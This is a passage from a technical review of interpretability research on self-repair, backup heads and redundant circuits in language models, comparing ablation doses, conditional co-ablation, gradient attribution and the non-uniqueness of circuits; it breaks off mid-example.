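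The other mechanism is anti-erasure, the suppressor pattern at the level of single neurons. A neuron that had been partly cancelling a head's output cancels less of it once the head is gone. A few neurons accounted for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the strongest repairing neuron alone compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. But the repairing neurons differed from prompt to prompt. For one Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in opposite directions, largely offsetting one another.

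Rushing and Nanda suggest that backup heads exist because several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it also writes a signal that the job is done. Ablating that head would remove the signal, so a later head would do the job. As evidence, they found that the backup name movers also move names in ordinary text, and that they start doing so on Wang and colleagues' task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Other heads, including some that perform very basic copying tasks, did not seem to be repaired. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

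### Treating an ablation as a dose

Earlier studies compared an intact network with an ablated one. Those two points cannot distinguish a component that switches on when a signal disappears from one that responds in proportion to the signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the signal by degrees in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

The researchers asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one attribute. In each model, a "core" of one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers then set the core to different values along the line between its activations on the two statements in a pair.

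Their scale for this is the dose, $\lambda$. If $a$ is the core's normal activation, $a'$ its activation on the partner statement and $m$ the midpoint between them, then

$$a(\lambda) = m + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a - a').$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. On the true statement, a dose of 1 leaves it at 5. A dose of 0 sets it to 3, which favours neither verdict, and a dose of −1 sets it to 1, as if the statement were false. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a dose of −1.5. This gives the rest of the network a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement does, though the researcher may think of it as removing the neuron's information.

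The common ablation methods therefore apply doses the researcher has not chosen. Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average if the data are balanced, but the same mean can amount to a large dose when a pair's two activations are close together. The largest dose Ahmad and colleagues recorded had a magnitude of 5.1. On the same balanced task, resample ablation is about equally likely to draw a replacement from a statement with the same verdict, which gives a dose near 1 and changes little, or from one with the opposite verdict, which gives a dose near −1. This would explain some of the variation between replacements that McGrath and colleagues saw, though not obviously the variation between tokens in ordinary text.

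At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each of a set of later "directions" supported the correct verdict. A direction here is a single neuron or a fixed part of what a head or layer writes. They replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement and recorded how far the preference for the correct verdict fell. For doses between −1 and 1, they found that the contribution approximately follows

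$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The first term is the direction's contribution when the core favours neither verdict, and the slope $\gamma$ describes how the direction responds to the core. A direction is a relay if its slope is positive, meaning that it passes on the core's signal, and a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning that it opposes that signal.

One Mistral neuron has a fitted line of about $-0.39 - 0.40\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the dose. It reduces support for the correct verdict by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 at dose 0, and it has almost no effect at dose −1. A researcher who compared only the intact model with dose 0 would see a gain of 0.40 and might call it compensation, even though the neuron still works against the correct verdict at dose 0. In this account, the counterweight opposes the core's signal from the start, and weakening the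 signal reduces that opposition without switching anything on.

### How well the dose account fits

Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The proportion may not hold for other components, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose output clearly promotes or suppresses words such as "true" and "fake". The slope test also did not check whether the relationship was linear.

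Ahmad and colleagues tested the line separately by fitting it to doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then predicting the results at ½ and −½. The predictions explained between 65 and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points did better, as did joining neighbouring measurements, so the response is smooth but not exactly linear. This counts against a sudden switch at one dose. It is weaker evidence about individual prompts, because the lines describe averages over hundreds of statement pairs, which could look smooth even if a component switched on at a different dose for each pair.

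Outside the range from −1 to 1, the response levels off and the line overpredicts it. Ordinary ablations often fall outside that range. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses that mean ablation gives to two name mover heads in GPT-2 small, and the dose was outside the range for 8% of sentence pairs for one head and 40% for the other.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on Wang and colleagues' circuit, using those two name movers as the core. Of the ten later heads that could respond, seven followed the law, all as counterweights. The strongest was a negative name mover with a slope of −0.89, followed by a backup head at −0.13. The other negative name mover had a curved response, which became nearly straight when they controlled the first negative name mover along with the core. The remaining two heads, both backups, had slopes too small to distinguish from zero.

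Those two heads fit poorly with the argument that the backups are really counterweights. Wang and colleagues listed them among the four backup heads that behaved most like the name movers. Of the other two, one is in the same layer as the core and so could not respond, and the other had a slope of only −0.02. The dose experiment therefore provides the least evidence about the heads that look most like true backups. It also altered only two of the three name movers, whereas Wang and colleagues ablated all three. Some backups may respond only when all three are ablated.

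### Released opposition or a backup

The evidence for released opposition is good where the later component already worked against the answer before the ablation. Wang and colleagues saw it in the negative name movers, McGrath and colleagues in late MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda in single neurons. Ahmad and colleagues add that the response is gradual and that the model's weights partly predict its size. Directions whose input weights more closely matched what the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, although the match did not predict whether the slope was positive or negative.

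The name "counterweight" implies more than the law establishes about components that did little before the ablation and contributed afterwards. In the table of made-up numbers, dose 1 is the intact network and dose 0 is the ablated one. After the ablation, the suppressor's contribution rises from −1.4 to 0 and the backup's rises from 0 to 1.4. Both therefore have a slope of −1.4 and count as counterweights, but the suppressor's own term is 0 and the backup's is 1.4. The law can describe an idle backup as making a constant contribution that the core's signal exactly cancels, but the backup still supplies most of the answer once the early head is gone. Several of the directions that Ahmad and colleagues measured in Llama have roughly this pattern, contributing almost nothing in the intact model and a small positive amount at dose 0.

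Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not cover a component that has almost no link to the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation, and that they have not ruled such components out. The intermediate doses do, however, show whether such a component responds gradually or only once the signal drops below some level.

They also have not shown that every case has the same cause. In the neurons they checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change. But they replaced the core's activation with another value instead of deleting it, and replacement need not shrink the residual stream. They accept that deletion does shrink it and that LayerNorm then contributes to self-repair, as Rushing and Nanda found. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, the compensating directions also restored only roughly 6 to 11% of the lost support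 for the verdict, compared with about 70% in Chinchilla's middle layers. The experiments are hard to compare because one changed one or two neurons and the other removed whole layers, but the dose account does not yet explain repair on the larger scale.

### Whether ablation underestimates a component

Researchers often say that self-repair makes ablation underestimate a component's importance, which is true of the direct effect but not of the total effect, since the total effect is what ablation measures. In both cases in the table, the early head writes 2.0 and ablation gives it a score of 0.6, so ablation underestimates the direct effect whichever explanation is right. Someone who wants to know whether disabling the head would stop the model from answering "Mary" needs the 0.6, provided that the replacement value matches the kind of disabling they mean. If the replacement value amounts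 to a dose of −1.5, ablation measures the effect of reversing the head's signal rather than removing it.

The choice between the two explanations matters more for a third quantity, the head's contribution to the intact model's answer. In the suppressor case, the head wrote 2.0 but its output also triggered 1.4 of opposition, so 0.6 is a fair account of its net contribution and 2.0 is too high. In the backup case, the whole 2.0 reached the output and the later component added nothing, so 0.6 is far too low, for the same reason that removing Suzy's throw understates what her rock did to the bottle. If most self-repair is released opposition, then, ablation scores are less misleading than they seem. McGrath and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask whether the layer that acts in the intact network is responsible or the parts that compensate for it, and they suggest approaching it through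 Halpern's work on actual causes.

Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about studies that only need to decide which components belong in a circuit, because a few components usually have much larger effects than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified. If later components restore 70% of a head's direct effect of 1.5, its total effect is 0.45, and a threshold of 0.5 excludes it. A head with a direct effect of 0.6 and no repair would pass. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components may also be more robust to ablation. If so, the errors would tend to affect the components researchers most want to find.

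Using direct effects instead would avoid this problem but could miss components that act through later ones. In Chinchilla, ablating early layers had large total effects on the answer but almost no direct effect. The heads in GPT-2 small that steer attention away from "John" would also be easy to miss, because they influence the answer mainly by changing what the name movers copy.

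## Finding backup components that single ablations miss

Researchers have tried two ways to find components that single ablations miss because other components can compensate for them. One is to search both by damaging a working run and by repairing a broken one. The other is to remove the components already known to matter and see which others become important.

### Combining noising and denoising

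Noising misses both members of an OR combination because corrupting one leaves the other working. Denoising finds both because restoring either one is enough. For an AND combination the results are reversed, and in the additive case each method finds both members.

Chen and colleagues prove this for gates whose receiving component feeds straight into the output. That condition matters in the triangle chain because the answer needs R as well as M or K. If the corrupted run lacks all three, restoring M or K alone leaves the answer wrong, so denoising one part at a time misses both derivations, just as noising did. Denoising finds them only if R is already in place, for example because the corrupted prompt changes the side lengths but keeps the rule.

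Search methods also differ in how many members of an OR combination they find. A greedy search, which removes connections cumulatively, keeps only one, as it did with M and K. Methods that train an adjustable on-off weight for every connection also keep only one, since a second would enlarge the circuit without improving its output. Gradient methods that score each connection while all the others stay intact find none.

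A circuit with only one member of each OR combination can still reproduce the model's output, so researchers call it faithful, in a third sense of the word. It can also be incomplete, because the other member of each combination can still perform the same function when the circuit is removed from the model. Searches that select for accuracy and small size therefore favour circuits that omit these substitutes.

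To fix this, Chen and colleagues measure each connection twice, once by corrupting it in the clean run and once by restoring it in the corrupted run, and keep it if the two effects add up to more than a threshold. The gradient version adds two gradient estimates. The version with trained weights runs the two searches separately and averages the results, because training on both goals at once can pull the weights in conflicting directions. Both versions take roughly twice as much computation as corrupting connections alone.

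They tested the combined search on GPT-2 small with three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a combined circuit hurt performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, and the gap was largest for the gradient method. The combined search was also more consistent across 30 runs with different random seeds. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the Mary-and-John task, two noising circuits differed on average in more connections than two combined circuits did, by about 22 with greedy search, about 90 with trained weights and about 5 with gradients.

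On their own, the combined circuits reproduced the model's output about as well as the noising circuits, except with the gradient method, where they did better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show an advantage over existing circuits. The advantage depends on what the circuit is used for. Leaving out a backup component does little harm to an explanation of the intact model's output, but it leads to wrong predictions about what will happen when someone disables part of the circuit.

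Denoising is less useful for finding a dormant backup. It copies in the backup's activation from the clean run, where the backup did very little, so restoring that activation has little effect. Finding the backup requires a run in which it has become active.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, produce such a run by ablating the components that normally do the job. Their procedure has five steps:

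1. Choose a primary set $S$ of components already known to matter.
2. Ablate every other component $u$ by itself and measure how far the output changes.
3. Ablate all of $S$ together and record the output as a new baseline.
4. With $S$ still ablated, ablate each $u$ as well and measure the change from the new baseline.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size in step 4, and rank the components by the difference.

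In the notation used for the triangle chain, the effect of $u$ after $S$ is removed is $E_{u|S} = E_{S \cup \{u\}} - E_S$, and the growth is $E_{u|S} - E_u$. The table applies this to the chain, with an extra line N that plays no part in the answer.

| Primary set | Candidate | Effect alone | Effect once the primary set is gone | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | K | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M | R | 1 | 1 | 0 |
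| M | N | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | K | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R and M | K | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When M is the primary set, ablating it increases only K's effect. R's effect is the same before and after, so the subtraction removes R from the ranking.

In a real model, Gong and colleagues measure the change in every logit at once. They define the size of a change as its variance across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, so the method does not require the right answer. For $n$ candidates, it takes $2n + 2$ evaluations of the model. Scoring GPT-2 small's heads took about six seconds on one GPU, and the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes.

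K and N look the same in the intact chain, since both are present and removing either has no effect. Gong and colleagues prove that this can happen in a stronger sense. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect, so no score based on those three quantities can separate them. Their construction fits the chain, because for values of 0 and 1,

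$$\max(M, K) = M + (1 - M)K.$$

When M is 1, K is multiplied by zero, so removing K or changing it slightly doesn't affect the answer. Once M is 0, the whole answer comes from K.

They also prove that the change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with members of the removed set. When the set is just M, this is the pairwise interaction $I_{MK} = 1$. Larger sets bring in interactions among three or more parts. Suppose the chain has a third derivation of 13, called L. Any two of M, K and L have an interaction of zero, because the remaining one still supplies the 13. The three-way interaction is

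$$I_{MKL} = E_{MKL} - E_{MK} - E_{ML} - E_{KL} + E_M + E_K + E_L = 1.$$

Testing L after removing M and K gives a growth of 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, with no need to calculate each term separately. But K and L still mask each other's effects if the primary set contains only M.

The terms can also cancel, as in the last row of the table, where K's interaction with M is 1, its interaction with R is 0, and the three-way interaction is −1. Removing R already makes the answer wrong, so removing K as well cannot make it worse. An ablation test can therefore miss a backup when the primary set is too large, as well as when it is too small.

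The subtraction also distinguishes the two kinds of compensation, which direct and total effects could not do. In the earlier table of made-up numbers, the effect of ablating the suppressor on the logit falls from 1.4 in the intact network to 0 once the early head is ablated, while the effect of ablating the backup rises from 0 to 1.4.

### Recovering GPT-2's backup name movers

In their main test, Gong and colleagues used the three name movers in GPT-2 small as the primary set and checked whether the method would find the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had listed. On their prompts, the intact model gave the correct name a logit 2.57 higher than the repeated name. Zero-ablating the heads reduced that margin as follows.

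| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the effects of removing each one alone. Removing only the name movers, or only the backups, produces no such excess, so a researcher who did just one of these would see no sign of the redundancy. About half the margin remains after the joint ablation, so other components also support the answer.

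Each ranking was scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation and 0.665 for the best attribution method that used only the intact model. Measuring effects after removing the name movers, without subtracting the effects measured before removal, gave 0.758.

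The result depended on which heads were in the primary set, not just on how much damage removing them did. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, loss of margin and overall change in the output. With these as primary sets, the AUC averaged about 0.40.

Wang and colleagues list only eight of the 141 candidate heads as backups, so a ranking can have an AUC of 0.941 and still place many other heads near the top. The top eight heads in the ranking included four of the listed backups, and the top 20 included six. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be real backups missing from the list, which used an arbitrary cut-off.

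That list also came from ablating the name movers, so it favours any method that also ablates them. Gong and colleagues therefore assembled a second reference set of five weak heads, using only attention patterns, copying behaviour and direct contributions in the intact model. On this set, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444.

Real backups are not perfectly dormant, though. With nothing ablated, ranking heads by how closely their output rises and falls with that of the name movers recovered the original eight backups with an AUC of 0.93. The impossibility proof does not apply to this score because it covers only scores computed from each component separately, and this one compares components with one another.

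The backups also responded gradually. As Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter, the average further loss from ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This resembles the nearly straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found. But the eight backups' combined contribution to the margin was already positive before the ablation, and it rose from 0.57 to 1.68, so as a group they increased their support for the answer rather than merely ceasing to oppose it.

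Adding the recovered heads made the circuit more complete. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers in both the full model and the circuit, then compared how far the margin fell in each. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.24 after they added the eight top-ranked heads. Adding eight random heads instead gave a gap of 0.50, and Wang and colleagues' documented circuit had a gap of 0.30. A small gap does not prove that the added heads are the right ones. Choosing eight heads by their effect after the ablation, without the subtraction, reduced the gap to 0.18, but only one of them was a documented backup.

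### Results on other behaviours and models

GPT-2's name task is the only one with a documented list of backups, so the wider tests are less direct. In one, Gong and colleagues removed a primary set of heads, then froze each remaining head at its original output to measure how much of the recovery depended on that head's response. The test covered 12 cases involving four groups of heads. Growth correlated positively with this measure in 11 of them, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

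They also tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. The primary set was four induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. In every model, ablating the primary set together with the ten top-ranked heads did more damage than ablating it with ten random heads. The ratio of damage ranged from 1.9 to 22 and averaged 6.7 across model families.

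Two gradient methods that used only the intact model averaged 6.9 and 6.6 on the same test, and single ablation beat conditional co-ablation on three of the eight models. Any set of heads scores well on this test if ablating it does a lot of damage, even if those heads were important all along. A high score is therefore weak evidence that conditional co-ablation finds backups outside GPT-2.

### Why gradient shortcuts miss components

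Ablating components individually becomes impractical when the components are neurons. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching every component from two forward passes and one backward pass. If $n$ is a component's clean activation, $n'$ its corrupted one and $m$ the output measure, the estimated change is

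$$\hat{I}_n = (n' - n) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial n}.$$

The gradient is the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change, and the estimate applies this rate all the way to the corrupted value. The rate does not hold that far when the output has levelled off, so the estimate misses redundancy more badly than the single ablation it approximates. In the earlier example of two neurons that saturate a third, removing one lowers B by 0.047, but the gradient estimate for either neuron is only 0.0007 because the curve is so flat when both are active.

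A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean activations. This solves the problem if both neurons move together from off to on, because the average then assigns each neuron 0.476, half of the joint loss of 0.952. If one moves while the other stays on, the average is 0.047 again. Gong and colleagues' comparison used a version that varied one attention layer at a time, and it recovered the backups with an AUC of just 0.581.

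Attention has a flat region of its own. A head turns its raw attention scores into weights that add up to one, so lowering one position's score shifts weight to the others. If two positions both contain the 13, the head loses nothing when attention moves between them. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient for a raw score can be close to zero in this situation even when the gradient for the resulting weight is large. If $s_j$ is the weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is the output's sensitivity to that weight, the gradient for the raw score is

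$$s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k).$$

If the two positions each have a weight of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 4, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0, so the paper changes the gradient calculation.

Kramár and colleagues handle saturated attention by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Their improved method, AtP*, also addresses a second source of false negatives, in which a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the answer's logit and later layers offset 1.9 of it, leaving a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the offset by 5%, the estimated effect is only 0.005, and the head drops far down the ranking.

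Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, ignoring that layer's contribution, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. If a single layer causes the whole offset, ignoring it gives an estimate of 2.0. In a 12-layer network, this would raise the head's average to about 0.19, enough for the head to be detected again. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop raised the rankings of three neurons that attribution patching had ranked much too low. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected if indirect effects cancelled most of the direct ones. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect paths.

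These corrections make attribution patching a better estimate of single patching, but even a perfect estimate would give M and K scores of zero. Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on the largest effect they might have missed. That limit is also on single effects, so a low value does not rule out redundancy.

Gradient methods do much better when they use the same before-and-after comparison as conditional co-ablation. Gong and colleagues calculated attribution scores with and without the name movers and ranked heads by the difference. The AUC rose from 0.650 to 0.911 for plain attribution patching and from 0.665 to 0.938 with GradDrop, almost matching the exact ablations. Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing the two states of the network. Unlike conditional co-ablation, the gradient versions still require the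 correct answer.

### A search that found no backup circuit

Not every search finds a substitute. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) examined how models choose between animate and inanimate nouns. A person such as an engineer is likely after "The bridge was inspected by the", while a cause such as a storm is more likely after "The bridge was flooded by the". Using EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, they found circuits that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

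They then removed each circuit and repeated the search on what was left. The best replacement restored at most 0.04% of the difference in any model. In a second test they removed only the 20 highest-scoring connections, and the best replacement restored between 1.6% and 5.6%. Those 20 connections were unusually important. Cutting them left at most 5.6% of the difference, while cutting any of the other sets of 20 they tried left at least 58%.

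This is good evidence against a compact second circuit that EAP-IG could find, but weaker evidence against redundancy inside the first circuit. The circuits were large, with 7 to 13% of all connections in three of the models, so removing a whole circuit could have removed a component and its backup together. Removing only 20 connections largely avoids that problem but creates another, because one of the highest-scoring connections carries the input to the first MLP layer. Without that connection, a later backup might lack the input it needs, just as K is no use once R is gone. Punzo and colleagues accept that their search could have missed a backup that is spread over many connections, or one that appears only with different data or a different objective.

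### Choosing a primary set

Conditional co-ablation finds substitutes for a primary set of components that the analyst already knows about. Gong and colleagues treat finding the primary set as a separate problem. The set need not be complete, since the AUC was still 0.94 with only one of the three name movers in it. Adding unrelated heads to the three name movers did more harm, lowering the AUC to 0.92 with one and 0.74 with four. Using other heads from the same circuit as the primary set also worked poorly, with an AUC of 0.69 for the heads that steer attention away from "John" and 0.36 for the induction heads.

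Leaving components out of the tested set can still be a problem when they share a function with those in it. In the models where Ahmad and colleagues found two core neurons, altering both changed later components more than altering either one. At low doses, the change was also larger than the two separate changes combined. Altering only one neuron had left the other carrying part of the signal.

In GPT-2 small, the name movers were fairly easy to find because they write directly to the answer. Overdetermination is harder to detect. In the triangle chain, single ablation flags only R, and K's growth is zero when R is the primary set. An analyst would have to guess M or K, or try every component in turn, which amounts to testing every pair. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which make 523,776 pairs.

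Denoising can provide a starting point if the corrupted run keeps everything else the answer needs, and so can measuring direct effects if the redundant components write straight to the output. Both methods may fail for redundant components early in the network, which act through many later components.

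## Several circuits that each suffice for one behaviour

In the triangle chain, either R and M or R and K are enough for the right answer, so a search that finds one pair has not found the only sufficient set. The same can happen with circuits in real networks.

The effect of ablation depends on how much the alternative circuits share. Both pairs contain R, so removing R still stops the model from answering correctly. If two sufficient circuits had no parts in common, ablating one part at a time would give every part a score of zero, as long as the leftover parts of the damaged circuit did not interfere with the intact one. On the same assumption, a researcher can test whether two circuits are separate by removing each one on its own and checking that the model still does the task.

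### Counting circuits in toy networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. When they ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, 85 circuits made no errors. They then tried to interpret each circuit as a combination of logic gates, and on average 535.8 interpretations fitted its activations. The median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

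These counts are weak evidence of how many separate routes a network contains. Adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit, so some of the 85 may be near copies. Méloux and colleagues also point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it.

### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2 small that differ as much as possible. Their search trains an on-off weight for every connection and penalises reusing connections from circuits already found. They set all omitted connections to zero, a stricter test than filling them with activations from a corrupted prompt.

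Two circuits for the Mary-and-John task had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the model's total. Both always ranked the correct name above the incorrect one. Of the 2,351 connections in at least one of the circuits, 96 were in both, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 2%. On eight other tasks, mostly tests of grammatical agreement, the overlap ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

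The penalty accounts for much of the difference between the circuits. Without it, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that overlapped by 18.5% to 26.4%. The success criterion also matters, and here the circuits only had to rank one name above another. When Chen, Jin and colleagues used another search method and required circuits to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap between any two circuits for the name task rose from 6.4% to 34%.

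Overlap also counts every connection equally, regardless of how much it contributes to the behaviour. Twenty searches with the penalty produced circuits that had only 11 connections in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Yet those 11 alone were more than 90% accurate. They included a path of three connections, from the input to the first MLP, then to a head in layer 10, then to the output, which was 86.7% accurate by itself. Cutting any one of the three in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. Single ablation would have missed all three, and the much larger joint effect is the usual sign of redundancy. The result is still puzzling, because the three connections form a single path, so cutting one should do as much damage as cutting two.

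Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that no single connection is indispensable. When they split the task by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each order that avoided all three connections. But when they combined the two orders, no search that excluded all three reached 80% accuracy.

The head in this path is one of the two negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, which normally lower the logit of "Mary". Working alone, it may favour "Mary" only because "John" occurs twice, so the head lowers the logit of "John" more. If so, the path passes the sufficiency test through a mechanism that does not explain how the intact model reaches its answer.

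The two low-overlap circuits also fail the test of whether they are separate. Removing the first from the full model leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 connections in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the names. Either the shared connections are essential to both circuits, or the rest of the damaged network interferes with the second. This result does not show that either circuit could take over from the other, although Chen, Jin and colleagues describe them as alternatives that are already active in normal operation.

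### What the theorem assumes

The same paper contains a theorem about when such pairs exist. If two sets of connections with little overlap contribute almost equally to the model's logits, and the model's answers are decisive enough, then both sets give the same answers as the full model. The proof relies on four assumptions:

- Each connection adds its own term to the residual stream, and there is no normalisation.
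- The effects on the logits add up, at least approximately, so keeping one connection does not change what another contributes.
- On every prompt the model's top answer leads the next by at least $\gamma$ logits, and a circuit's logits differ from the full model's by less than $\gamma/2$.
- Two low-overlap sets with nearly equal contributions exist.

The third assumption keeps the model's top answer from changing. If "Mary" leads by 2 logits and no logit moves by more than 0.9, then at worst "Mary" falls by 0.9 and "John" rises by 0.9, which leaves "Mary" ahead by 0.2.

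The fourth is close to what one would want to prove. Chen, Jin and colleagues support it with a counting argument. They sort sets of connections into bins by their effect on the logits. If there are more sets than bins, at least two sets must share a bin. If there are many more sets than bins, two sets in the same bin must also have little overlap.

However, the number of bins grows with every prompt. The proof's simplified version of GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 removable connections, which give about 6 × 10⁴⁵ sets of 78. If each prompt produces one number that can fall into 100 bins, 23 prompts create 10⁴⁶ bins. There are then more bins than sets, so the argument no longer guarantees that any two sets match, though matching sets may still exist.

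Sharing a bin also shows only that two circuits match each other, so both could be wrong in the same way. Only the third assumption ties them to the full model. The first two assumptions exclude normalisation and the responses of later components, both of which contribute to self-repair. The theorem makes multiple circuits plausible in a mostly additive network, but the evidence for them in real models comes from the experiments.

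### Different circuits, possibly one mechanism

Circuits that look different can work the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C again, and must continue with D. They varied how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters). In the largest model, circuits for different frequency bands overlapped by only 37% on average. But circuits from repeated searches within one band overlapped by only 39%, so most of the variation came from the search rather than from token frequency.

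They then tested whether the differences mattered. Connections found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own band. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five input conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' explanation resembles the order effect in the triangle chain. Their greedy search keeps only one of two interchangeable connections, and a small difference in the inputs can decide which. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) responds to this problem by trying to recover all the minimal circuits instead of a single greedy solution.

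To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised pairing after another. Ablations confirmed that six models used different components for the two tasks. Connections specific to one task did not help with the other.

Good transfer is strong evidence that these models do not have separate circuits for rare and common tokens. It is weaker evidence for a single mechanism, because two independent routes that could each copy any token would also transfer perfectly. Bayat Makou and colleagues accept this, and say their results directly support the claims that circuit searches are unstable and minimal circuits are not unique, but not the claim that the model has several independent pathways. Their removal tests are evidence against a complete second route, since accuracy after removing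 a circuit was zero in 69 of the 75 cases and at most 0.44% in the rest.

### Breaking an answer and supporting it

Disjoint sets that each break an answer are easy to mistake for disjoint sets that each support it. The triangle chain has two minimal sets of each kind:

| What the set does | Minimal sets |
|---|---|
| Supports the answer when everything else is gone | R and M; R and K |
| Breaks the answer when removed | R; M and K |

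Both supporting sets contain R, but the breaking sets share no parts. Every supporting set must include at least one member of every breaking set, since otherwise removing the breaking set would leave the supporting set intact. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves more generally that, if adding parts never stops a circuit from working, the smallest circuit is the smallest set that includes a member of every breaking set, and the smallest breaking set is the smallest set that includes a member of every circuit. Its experiments used small image classifiers.

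If ablating either of two disjoint sets of components breaks the model's answer, the answer depends on something from each set, which is closer to an AND combination than to redundancy.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

The distinction affects how to interpret an unusually thorough experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026). The interpretability company Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz followed this up by investigating how many neurons such a change needs, using groups of 12 in smaller models. Each group has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

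Each question required two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model must identify Simba and then Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a simpler question, in this case "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" A subset of the 12 flips the answer if patching it gives "Simba" a higher logit than "Scar". Patching 12 random neurons never flipped the answer.

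| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest flipping subset, range and median | Questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1–6, median 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1–8, median 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1–7, median 2 | 7 of 8 |

So the full group was rarely necessary, and often two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. Yavuz identified these subsets from the logits and did not check them by generating text.

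The two disjoint subsets are breaking sets. Patching typically lowered the logit of the right answer (here "Scar") and raised that of the intermediate answer (here "Simba") by similar amounts. The subsets therefore show that the model can be pushed towards "Simba" in two ways, but not that it had two ways of reaching "Scar". Some of the effect was general disruption, because patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also substantially lowered the right answer's lead.

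Disjoint flipping subsets can arise from simple addition. Suppose that six neurons each reduce the right answer's lead by 1 logit when patched:

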